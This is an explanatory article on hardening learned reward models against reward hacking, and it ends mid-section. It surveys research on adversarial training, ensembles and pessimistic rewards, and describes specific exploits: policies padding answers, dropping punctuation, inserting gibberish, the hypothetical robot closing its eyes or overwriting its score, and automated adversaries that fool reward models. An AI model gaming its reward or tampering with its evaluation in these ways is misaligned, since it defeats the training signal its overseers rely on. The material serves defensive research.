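# Counterexample resistance: hardening learned reward functions against reward hacking

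## The 2016 proposal and the problem it addresses

Counterexample resistance is a proposed defence against reward hacking, in which an AI system earns high reward in a way its designer did not intend. It applies when part of the reward function is a machine-learning model. Such a model makes mistakes, and a system in training can exploit any that increase its reward. The defence is to look for these mistakes before the system exploits them and train the reward function on them with the correct answers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) named the idea and described it in three sentences, in a list of ten possible defences. Researchers first applied it at scale years later, to the reward models of language models.

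### The cleaning robot and the learned reward

The 2016 paper illustrates reward hacking with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, in which a reward function gives the results of its actions a numerical score and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the designer rewards the robot for seeing no messes, it can earn the reward by closing its eyes instead of cleaning. If the reward is for each mess cleaned, it may make messes to clean up. If the reward tracks bleach consumption, which normally rises with the amount of cleaning, the robot may pour bleach down the drain.

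These hacks can happen without a learned reward, because the designer wrote down the wrong quantity or relied on a sensor that the robot controls. Counterexample resistance addresses another cause, which the paper lists as "abstract rewards". Nobody can write "this office is clean" as a formula over camera pixels, so the designer has to train a neural network on examples to recognise a clean office, and the network's output becomes the robot's reward. Neural networks have adversarial counterexamples, which are inputs, found by deliberate search, that a learned model scores wrongly. Amodei and colleagues add that a learned reward over many dimensions may have "pathologically high values along at least one dimension". One such dimension is enough to cause reward hacking, because reinforcement learning searches for high values.

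Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation for why a network that does well on ordinary tests can still have such spikes. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If every input changes by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With made-up values of ε = 0.01, m = 0.1 and n = 100,000, the sum grows by 100, though no single input changes by more than 0.01. Most modern networks consist largely of nearly linear parts, so small changes can add up in them too. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, pointed out that these networks extrapolate linearly far from the training data, so the estimated reward goes toward plus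 or minus infinity on extreme inputs.

### What the paper proposed

For learned components with this weakness, Amodei and colleagues point to existing research on resisting counterexamples. They name one method, adversarial training, which means finding inputs that fool a model and training it on them with the right answers. A hardened reward model is one that has been trained this way. They say architectural decisions and weight uncertainty may also help, but they develop neither idea. The suggestion about architecture fits the linear account, since Goodfellow and colleagues found some strongly non-linear kinds of network less vulnerable. Weight uncertainty means keeping a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number. The model's output then has a spread, and a wide spread on a strange input is a reason to doubt a high score.

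The caveat follows at once. Adversarial counterexamples are "just one manifestation of reward hacking", so resisting them addresses only a subset of the problem.

Existing research was mostly about classifying images. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error rate on adversarial images from 89.4 to 17.9 percent by training it on such images. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86 to 90 percent, so the improvement came from searching for damaging inputs. The hardened network still had high confidence in its mistakes, averaging 81.4 percent on the adversarial images it misclassified.

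Adversarial examples are easier to label for image classifiers than for reward models. A slightly altered image of a 3 is still a 3, so the training procedure can copy the label from the original. An exploit of a reward model may not be a slight alteration of any existing example, so a person or another system has to judge whether the office in the picture is actually dirty.

The same list includes "adversarial reward functions", which are easy to confuse with counterexample resistance. In that proposal, the reward function is itself an agent that explores to find situations that the system in training rates high and a human rates low. Amodei and colleagues compare this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and another learns to detect them, and they require the checking agent to be in some sense more powerful than the agent it checks. Counterexample resistance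 is less demanding, because the reward model remains an ordinary network that takes no actions, and the designer uses any available techniques for making networks harder to fool.

Later work merges the two ideas. Leike and colleagues suggested training agents to discover weaknesses in the reward model, with the user reviewing each discovery and adding it to the training data. They warned that this could require more human feedback than anyone can afford. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues later built an automated search of this kind in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025). They raise the same concern about the 2016 version, saying that human annotators in that role would be expensive, and add that the 2016 paper never implemented it.

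### Which hacks a better reward model could stop

Leike and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds. In reward gaming, the reward function runs exactly as built but gives high reward to behaviour nobody wanted. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward: the human feedback, the observation that the reward model receives, the model's code, or the memory register that holds the score. Better reward models can in principle fix gaming, but they do little against tampering, because an accurate model is no use once the agent controls its inputs or outputs. Preventing tampering requires secure software and hardware.

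Suppose the robot discovers that a certain pattern of wax on the floor makes the network give a dirty room a perfect score. That is gaming, and training the network on a few labelled pictures of waxed, dirty floors might fix this. More pictures won't help if the robot overwrites the stored score. Closing its eyes is harder to classify. It counts as tampering because it corrupts the observation, and a model that receives only black frames cannot determine whether the office is clean. But a designer could give the model the robot's whole history, including the moment the camera went dark, and train it to score that moment low. So the boundary between gaming and tampering depends partly on how much information the reward model receives.

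As an example of gaming in practice, Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment on Atari games. The experimenters trained a reward model fully, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's estimate of the agent's performance kept rising while the actual game score fell sharply. Leike and colleagues say that possibly the greatest weakness of the whole approach is that it is unclear whether better reward models can prevent this in practice. They note one obstacle for the agent, which can only show the reward model images it reaches by playing. A language model doesn't face this obstacle, because the reward model directly scores the text that the language model writes.

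### Three formulas

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in what became its standard form:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct answer, θ the network's parameters, L the penalty for a wrong answer, and E an average over the data. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change to each input that most increases the penalty. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the parameters to make even that worst-case penalty small. If the expression is close to zero, no permitted attack works.

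The guarantee covers only changes in S. For images, Mądry and colleagues let S contain only small changes to each pixel. Even so, their network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, classified only 46 percent of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried. Reward models have no agreed S. The agent may produce any output within its reach, and Leike and colleagues thought it unclear how to define a permitted change in general.

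The second formula trains the reward model. In language-model training, a reward model is a network fitted to human comparisons: people see two answers to a prompt x and pick the better one, a, over the other, b. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, sets the probability of that choice at σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises

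−E[ log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ) ]

The penalty shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. If it leads by 2, the predicted probability of the preference is 88 percent and the penalty is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the penalty is 2.13. The penalty depends only on score differences between answers in the data, so an answer unlike any of them can end up with almost any score. In principle, adversarial training is easy to add, because a counterexample becomes one more pair, with the exploit as the less preferred answer, b.

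The third formula trains the language model, known in this role as the policy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model's score as the reward and charges for distance:

max over π of E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The policy π writes answers y, and π₀ is the policy before this training. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀ by averaging, over π's own answers, the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. The weight λ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. (Many papers call it β, but the next formula uses that letter for something else.) For example, drawing 1,000 answers from π₀ and keeping the highest-scoring one gives a KL divergence of about 5.9. The penalty is included because the reward model is most reliable near the answers it was trained on. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization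 in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, judge that the penalty alone has not been enough to prevent reward hacking.

### The overoptimization curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how much damage an imperfect reward model does, and how soon. Collecting fresh human judgements throughout training would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels, with sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained policies against the proxies. Every answer therefore had both a proxy reward, which the policy was trained on, and a gold reward, which stood for what people want.

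The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward climbed, peaked and fell. Overoptimization is the stage after the peak, when the two part company. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, the logarithm is natural, and R = 0 is the level of the untrained policy. Roughly, α measures how much real improvement the proxy offers at the start, and β how fast its errors eat that improvement up. Across proxies of different sizes Gao and colleagues could hold α constant, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. They read the fall as growing robustness, on the view that β mostly reflects answers outside the range the proxy trained on.

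The gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β × d, and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β). The values below are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

| α | β | d at peak | KL at peak | Gold reward at peak | d at return to zero | KL at return to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 7.39 | 55 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 | 12.18 | 148 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.09 | 7.39 | 55 |

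Cutting β by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4, lets training reach nearly three times the KL divergence before gold reward starts to fall, and raises the highest attainable gold reward by about a third. Successful hardening should move the peak in this way. The last row shows the risk that adversarial training also makes the reward model worse at judging ordinary answers. If α falls in proportion to β as a result, the peak stays at the same KL divergence but is lower. Gao and colleagues did not test hardening. Their β fell because they used larger proxy models, so the curve can be used to measure hardening, but it isn't evidence that hardening works.

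They varied the KL penalty and found that, in their setting, it acted like early stopping. It determined how far along the curve a policy went but did not raise the curve. They suspected that this result depended on training settings. Hardening the reward model is an attempt to change the curve.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge limits to the formula. It fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The gold model is not a person, so the experiment does not capture any gap between the labels people give and what they want. The policies of 2022 were also too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and they warned that the trends may break down once policies can.

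Later studies have found the same hump. Rafailov and colleagues found it in methods that train directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found it in creative writing with judges that give their verdicts as text. One policy, trained against a judge that reasons before answering, peaked at a gold rating of 803 on an Elo scale like that used in chess and had fallen to 501 by step 460. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test, but judges that answered without reasoning trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two types of judge also differed in how they learned, so reasoning may not be the cause. A hardened reward model's accuracy on a fixed test is therefore weak evidence that hardening worked. A better test is to train a policy against the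 model and see where the gold rating peaks.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a range over which √log M rises by only 40 percent, so adding ordinary comparisons raises the peak gold reward slowly. But the proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs has no information about the rewards. Adversarial training picks pairs because the reward model gets them wrong, so the theorem does not cover it.

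## The case for training reward models on their own counterexamples

Reinforcement learning will find a reward model's errors even if the designer doesn't look for them. As the policy trains, its answers move away from those the reward model learned from, and training favours whichever new answers score highest, whether or not the scores are correct. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this shift as predictable whenever the evaluator stays fixed while the policy trains. Proponents of hardening conclude that designers should search for the errors before the policy learns to exploit them.

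The KL penalty does not correct the reward model's errors, and it also limits real improvements. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that a designer wants the policy to move away from its starting point when the gain in reward is trustworthy.

Bukharin and colleagues also argue that automated attacks measure robustness more directly than the only reliable test they knew of, which was to train a policy and see how long reward hacking took to appear. That test requires expensive human evaluation and can miss small failures. With an automated attack, researchers can instead measure how often it finds a bad answer with a high score.

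### Ensembles slow reward hacking

The 2016 remark about weight uncertainty led to a simpler defence, the reward model ensemble. The designer trains several reward models separately and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. If one model scores an answer highly and the others do not, the high score is probably an error.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this with a gold model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had done. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and in some runs flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They combined the scores in two cautious ways, using either the lowest of the five or the average minus a multiple of the variance. With best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, both rules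 prevented overoptimization even at n = 12,500. In reinforcement learning the rules only reduced it, and stopping it also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models from scratch, identical except for the random seed, and made five reward models from each. Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles from a single run. In a summarization test with best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by the ensemble from different runs beat the starting policy's summaries 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for the ensemble from a single run and 85.3 percent for a single reward model.

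Even the varied ensembles allowed some hacks. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8 percent in the preference data to about 50 percent. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and became short and dropped their numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. All the members of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so the hacks could not be detected from disagreement among them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar limit when training on school mathematics problems. A panel of evaluator models made training smoother, but late in training the reward still rose while accuracy fell.

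### How Adv-RM finds and labels errors

Bukharin and colleagues measured how well disagreement between two reward models predicts the quality of an answer. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on answers written to provoke disagreement. Penalizing disagreement throughout policy training, as some ensembles do, may therefore add mostly noise, but extreme disagreement is good evidence that an answer is bad. Their method, Adv-RM, uses extreme disagreement to find counterexamples and label them without human help.

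The method starts with a target reward model, R₁, and a second one, R₂. An adversary, which is itself a language model, learns by reinforcement learning to write answers that R₁ scores well and R₂ scores badly. Its reward for each answer is

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise

The threshold T is the average score that R₁ gives to the language model's answers to the same prompt from before any of this training. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. C is a penalty of 25 for answers that the target scores below T. (They list C as −25 and also subtract it, which would make it a bonus, but their explanation requires a penalty.) They rescale both reward models' scores so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. With λ = 10 and T = 0, the reward is as follows.

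| R₁ | R₂ | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 + 20 = 21 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 − 14 = −12.5 |
| −0.5 | any | −0.5 − 25 = −25.5 |

The target scores the second row's answer higher than the first row's, but the second answer earns far less because R₂ also scores it highly. An answer that both models scored at 3 would earn −27, less than one that failed to reach the threshold. Training therefore steers the adversary away from answers that both models overrate. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss such answers. The lists and long summaries that whole ensembles overrated are examples of this error.

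The large λ is necessary because, if the two scores had equal weight, the adversary could earn reward from an answer that both models rated highly, as long as their scores differed. In a test with a gold model, equal weights cut the attack's success rate from 93 to 16 percent, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

The remaining steps turn the adversary's output into training data:

1. A filter keeps an answer only if R₁ scores it above the threshold and the disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average on ordinary answers.
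2. Each surviving answer becomes the rejected half of a preference pair. The preferred half is an ordinary answer to the same prompt, chosen from those that R₁ scores above average.
3. About 1,000 of these pairs join the original human comparisons, and a new reward model trains on the combined data from scratch.
4. A second round attacks the new reward model and adds the errors it finds.

Adv-RM labels the adversarial answer in each new pair as worse because the second model gives it a very low score. No person looks at the pairs, which avoids the labelling cost that made the 2016 version look impractical. Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because their attack was "no longer successful" when rerun on the hardened model, but a different search might still find errors.

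### What Adv-RM achieved

Bukharin and colleagues first attacked three leading reward models, all unhardened. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model scored the adversarial answer above an ordinary one while the judge preferred the ordinary one. With human judges, the attack succeeded 100 percent of the time on Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83 percent on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79 percent on Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. Four annotators judged 50 samples per method, so the two lower figures have standard errors of five to six percentage points. Replacing words with synonyms, or training a policy for too long, succeeded 13 to 24 percent of the time.

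The reward models made crude errors. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another, so each model needs its own search for counterexamples. Language-model judges were less consistent than people. One judge put the attack success rate against the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron at only 24 percent, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect that adversarial answers can fool language-model judges too.

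These success rates show that the attack is strong. To test whether hardening helps, Bukharin and colleagues trained policies against their own smaller, 8-billion-parameter reward models. With real preference data, policies trained against the hardened model kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one. The hardened model was also slightly more accurate on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, at 84.0 percent against 83.3, so there was no sign that hardening had made it worse at judging ordinary answers.

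In the experiment with a gold model, though, Adv-RM only slightly improved the best performance reached during training. Its larger effect was to delay the decline from overoptimization. A designer who could measure true quality at every step and stop at the right moment would gain little from Adv-RM. Most designers can't, so a reward model that makes overlong training less harmful is useful to them.

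The strongest competitor was RRM (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which adds training pairs that set an answer to the prompt against a random answer to another prompt. The reward model then has to learn whether an answer fits its prompt, and it can rely less on features such as length and format. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, RRM raised a reward model's RewardBench accuracy from 80.6 to 84.2 percent. Bukharin and colleagues found training with Adv-RM much more stable than with RRM, which suggests that searching for errors adds something that random pairs don't, as Goodfellow and colleagues had found with images. A designer can also combine the two methods, since both only add training data.

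About 1,000 adversarial examples gave the best policies. Larger amounts made the policies worse, and Bukharin and colleagues think this is probably because the adversary's answers resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them. Two rounds of hardening also triple the compute needed for training, from 224 GPU-hours to 672. Ordinary training takes 32 GPU-hours for the reward model and 192 for the policy, and each round adds 192 for the adversary and 32 for a new reward model.

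Later results are mixed. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained against hardened reward models stayed closer to their starting point and produced answers that a language-model judge preferred. But *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that retraining a reward model on known hacks did not prevent reward hacking.

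### REFORM: the reward model guides the search

Adv-RM requires a second reward model and a separately trained adversary. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, which instead uses the reward model's own scores to guide the search for counterexamples. REFORM also searches for good answers that the reward model scores too low, which Adv-RM does not search for.

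To find a good answer that the reward model underrates, REFORM starts with a policy that already follows the human preferences in the data. It builds the answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it picks, from the policy's five most likely tokens, the one that gives the unfinished answer the lowest reward, with an adjustment for fluency. The result should still be a good answer, because every token is among a well-behaved policy's most likely choices. To find a bad answer that the reward model overrates, REFORM uses a policy trained on the same preferences with the labels reversed, and picks the tokens that raise the reward. Nobody has to judge the answers, because each label depends on which policy wrote the answer. Pathmanathan and Huang say that human labels could improve the data further.

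In one REFORM example, a user asks how to attack a bank's computers. The reward model gave 3.3 and 2.1 to the two answers in the original data, both of which helped the user. REFORM produced a refusal full of misspellings and stray capital letters, which the reward model scored at −1.2. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gets labels similarly for models that check reasoning step by step. A generator takes a correct step and learns to introduce an error that the checker will miss.

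REFORM searches for variants of only the 5 percent of training pairs that the reward model orders most confidently, because earlier work suggested that these pairs have the most influence on what the model learns. REFORM adds a variant to the training data only if it reverses the reward model's ordering. On Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, this raised the number of pairs from 42,537 to 46,790, whereas RRM would have raised it to 340,296.

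Pathmanathan and Huang then tested the reward models on answers altered in four ways: padding, capitalized harmful words, repeated harmful phrases and misspellings. On average, REFORM's accuracy fell less than that of an ordinary reward model or one trained with RRM, although it did slightly worse on capitalization. In the 2026 conference version, Pathmanathan and Huang report an average robustness gain of 35 to 45 percent. On unaltered answers, accuracy fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on the Anthropic data and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on a second dataset, BeaverTails. Each test used 512 examples, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

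When Pathmanathan and Huang continued training the existing reward model on the new corrective pairs alone, its accuracy on BeaverTails dropped to 51.5 percent, barely better than guessing. Retraining from scratch on the old and new data together avoided this drop, as it did in Adv-RM.

REFORM still relies on the KL penalty. Its new pairs train the reward model to prefer a garbled refusal to a fluent harmful answer, so a policy might learn to write garbled refusals. Pathmanathan and Huang reply that the policy should get its fluency from the starting model, which the penalty keeps it close to. Policies trained against the REFORM model were about as readable as before and slightly less harmful. But these runs used early stopping, so they are weaker evidence about long training than the Adv-RM experiments.

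### Pessimistic reward models

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, tried to make the KL penalty unnecessary. Their method, PET, fine-tunes a reward model so that it gives low scores to the policy's favourite answers unless the human comparisons support high ones. It solves

min over r, max over π of [ V(r, π) − V(r, π_ref) ] + w · L(r)

Here V(r, π) is the average score that reward model r gives to the answers of policy π, and π_ref is a fixed reference policy. L(r) is the Bradley-Terry penalty for disagreeing with the human comparisons, and w is its weight. The formula has the same form as the one Mądry and colleagues used for images, with the policy as the attacker. The first term lowers the score of the answers the policy has found, relative to ordinary answers. The second stops the reward model from giving everything new a low score.

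These games are often unstable, because the policy has to keep adapting to a changing reward model. Xu and colleagues avoid training a policy during the game by using best-of-n sampling as the attacker. For each prompt, the procedure draws 64 answers from a fixed language model and picks the one the current reward model scores highest. It then adjusts the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to a reference answer while still fitting the human comparisons. The process repeats with new prompts. The attacker in PET can therefore use any answer the language model is likely to write in 64 attempts.

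PET uses no new labels and does not determine whether a particular answer is bad. It treats high scores as unreliable when the comparison data don't support them, so a good answer unlike anything in the data can lose reward along with the exploits.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, using policies and reward models with 1 billion parameters. A larger language model judged how often each policy's summary beat one written by a person.

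| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the penalty, training against the ordinary reward model ruined the policy, but training against the pessimistic one gave the best result in the table. Adding the penalty to the pessimistic model made the policy worse, which Xu and colleagues attribute to too much caution. A later version of the work, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, is subtitled "KL Regularization is Not Necessary".

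The experiment supports that claim for this task, but PET beat ordinary training with a well-chosen penalty by only 0.6 percentage points. Its advantage was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the true reward was known. PET scored 98.3 on that task, compared with 91.8 for ordinary training with the penalty and 95.0 for the best competing method.

Xu and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the policy PET finds performs nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the comparison data covers adequately, and that the gap shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward function.

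## Whether a hardened reward model resists exploits it has not seen

Adversarial training corrects known errors in a reward model, but researchers disagree about how much else it corrects. Proponents expect the model to learn general lessons from its counterexamples, such as that padding does not improve an answer, and so to resist exploits missing from its training data. Critics expect it to learn only the errors in the new data, leaving others for the policy to find. This disagreement matters less to a designer who can pay people to keep labelling the policy's newest answers.

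The dispute is about robustness transfer, the degree to which training against one kind of attack protects against another.

### A safety classifier that became harder to fool

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) faced the same question in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, when they hardened a classifier rather than a reward model. A language model added one sentence to a short story, and the classifier had to block any sentence in which a character got hurt. Contractors first wrote examples of injuries that the classifier missed. GPT-3 then paraphrased those examples. In the last round, the contractors used a rewriting tool that highlighted the words that most affected the injury score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The three rounds added about 19,000 labelled examples to the training data.

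The average time to find a new miss rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it.

Some of this protection did transfer, since training on the handwritten and paraphrased examples already slowed down the tool-assisted attack. Examples that fooled the final classifier also tended to fool the earlier ones, so most of the remaining errors were old ones that training had not fixed.

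But the attacks still worked on the hardened classifier, and took under half an hour. Hardening also didn't change the error rate on ordinary stories, where every version of the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injuries. The contractors mostly found borderline cases, especially against the hardened versions. When the researchers used the tool with different tactics, the classifier missed much more blatant injuries, so it may have learned partly to recognise the contractors' habits. Doubling the work needed to find an exploit also hinders a person paid by the hour more than a policy that writes many thousands of answers during training.

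### Transfer between attacks on reward models

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin ran the first evaluation of robustness transfer across attacks on reward models, in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They took 100 prompts, each with one good answer and three bad ones, and kept only prompts on which every model under test ranked the good answer first. The attacker edits a bad answer until it outscores the good one. They tried three kinds of edit:

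- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- Gradient-guided swaps replace tokens using the HotFlip method, which estimates from the reward model's gradients which replacement will raise the score. The attacker needs access to the model's parameters.
- Plausible word swaps use another language model to propose words that fit the context.

At each step, the search makes 16 variants of each of the 16 versions of the answer it has kept, scores all 256, and keeps the best 16. It runs for up to 512 steps. A separate attack inserts an unrelated sentence into the good answer and succeeds if the score goes up at all.

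Tamber and colleagues then hardened a reward model with 3 billion parameters in several ways. For simple edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences, the training procedure makes one such change to each answer and adds the penalty

w · max(0, r(x, ã) − r(x, a))²

where a is the original answer, ã the altered one and w the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero unless the damage raises the score. No person has to label anything, because a random corruption should not make an answer better. Another method, projected gradient descent (PGD), follows Mądry and colleagues and shifts the numerical representations of the tokens by a small amount instead of changing the words. Paraphrase training pushes the scores of an answer and its paraphrase together. The combined method uses everything except paraphrases.

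The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded at a medium strength of training, with the average number of edits in brackets.

| Trained against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
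| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Training on one type of exploit gives some protection against others, but the amount varies. Training on gradient-guided swaps protects against simple edits nearly as well as training on simple edits does, but training on simple edits protects much less well against gradient-guided swaps. Only training on inserted sentences nearly eliminates the inserted-sentence attack. None of the methods trains on plausible word swaps, so these swaps are the cleanest test of transfer, and even the combined method lowers their success rate by only 2.3 percentage points.

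The number of edits is more informative than the success rate, because a low success rate can mean just that the attacker stopped early. Tamber and colleagues showed this with a retriever, a model that finds passages for a search engine. When they limited the attacker's search to 64 candidates per step and 128 steps, hardening appeared to reduce the success rate far more than it did under the full search.

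The table's averages count each failed attack as 512 edits. Among successful attacks only, combined training raised the approximate average from 68 to 136 for simple edits, from 73 to 141 for gradient-guided swaps, and from 45 to 70 for plausible word swaps. The hardened figures understate the improvement because they exclude answers that survived all 512 steps. Hardening therefore about doubled the number of edits needed for the two attacks used in training, as it did for the injury classifier, and increased it by about half for plausible word swaps, which were not used in training. This is more transfer than the success rates suggest, but the hardened model is still far from immune.

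A plausible swap can also leave an answer just as good, so Tamber and colleagues suspect that many of the score increases after a single swap are harmless. This explanation is less convincing when a bad answer has had dozens of swaps.

Training against one attack can make another easier. With rerankers, which reorder search results, training on inserted sentences raised the success rate of gradient-guided swaps from 97.9 to 100 percent. Larger models are not reliably harder to attack. Among three unhardened Skywork reward models, the one with 3 billion parameters was generally harder to attack than those with 1 billion and 8 billion.

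These attacks all begin with a real answer. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to find meaningless text that leading unhardened reward models score above good answers. Adv-RM would miss this kind of error because it searches through readable text.

### Policies trained against the hardened model

The policy in training also attacks the reward model, but it uses none of these editing methods. Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies against an ordinary reward model and against hardened ones, then had a language model compare their answers. With a KL weight of 0.01, the policy trained against the most strongly hardened model won 46.5 percent of comparisons with the ordinary model's policy and lost 42.5 percent. With a weight of 0.02, it won 45.8 percent and lost 38.9 percent. The rest were ties. The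 policies trained against hardened models also drifted less.

This is evidence of useful transfer, because the policies were free to find their own exploits. The strongly hardened reward model had fitted ordinary preference data slightly worse than the unhardened one, so its advantage did not come from scoring ordinary answers more accurately.

The gain is small, though. At the lower KL weight, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model beat the model from before reinforcement learning in 55.5 percent of comparisons, and the policy trained with the strongly hardened one beat it in 57.7 percent. The experiment also had no gold reward, so it cannot show whether hardening changed when overoptimization begins. The judge was a language model, so it may have overrated adversarial answers too.

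### Detecting exploits instead of training them away

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around. Their alternative, ARA, leaves the reward model as it is and adds a second network that checks each high score as it arrives, estimating whether the answer got that score by exploiting the reward model.

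In the first stage, two models train against each other while the reward model stays frozen. The hacker is a language model that learns to get high scores without being caught. Its reward is

R + λ log A

with a KL penalty to keep its text plausible. R is the reward model's score, and A is the auditor's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the answer is genuine. The logarithm falls steeply as A approaches zero, so obvious exploits cost the hacker a lot.

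The auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations, the numbers from which the reward model computes its score. It needs examples of both kinds. The genuine ones are preferred answers from the human comparisons, which Beigi and colleagues check against a measure of real performance. The hacker supplies the exploits, but some of its high-scoring answers may be good, so a filter ranks them by

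S = (1 − C) · G

G is how far the hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, divided by how far the preferred answer outscores the rejected one. If the three answers score 4, 2 and 1, G is 2. C compares two directions in activation space, from the rejected answer to the hacker's answer and from the rejected answer to the preferred one. It is 1 if the directions match and lower if they differ. An answer with G = 2 and C = 0.2 gets S = 1.6, which marks it as a likely exploit because it scores very high but bears little resemblance to the improvement that people preferred.

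In the second stage, an ordinary policy trains on the gated reward

R · A^γ

where γ sets how severe the gate is. With γ = 3, an answer that the auditor rates at 0.9 keeps 73 percent of its reward, and one rated at 0.2 keeps less than 1 percent.

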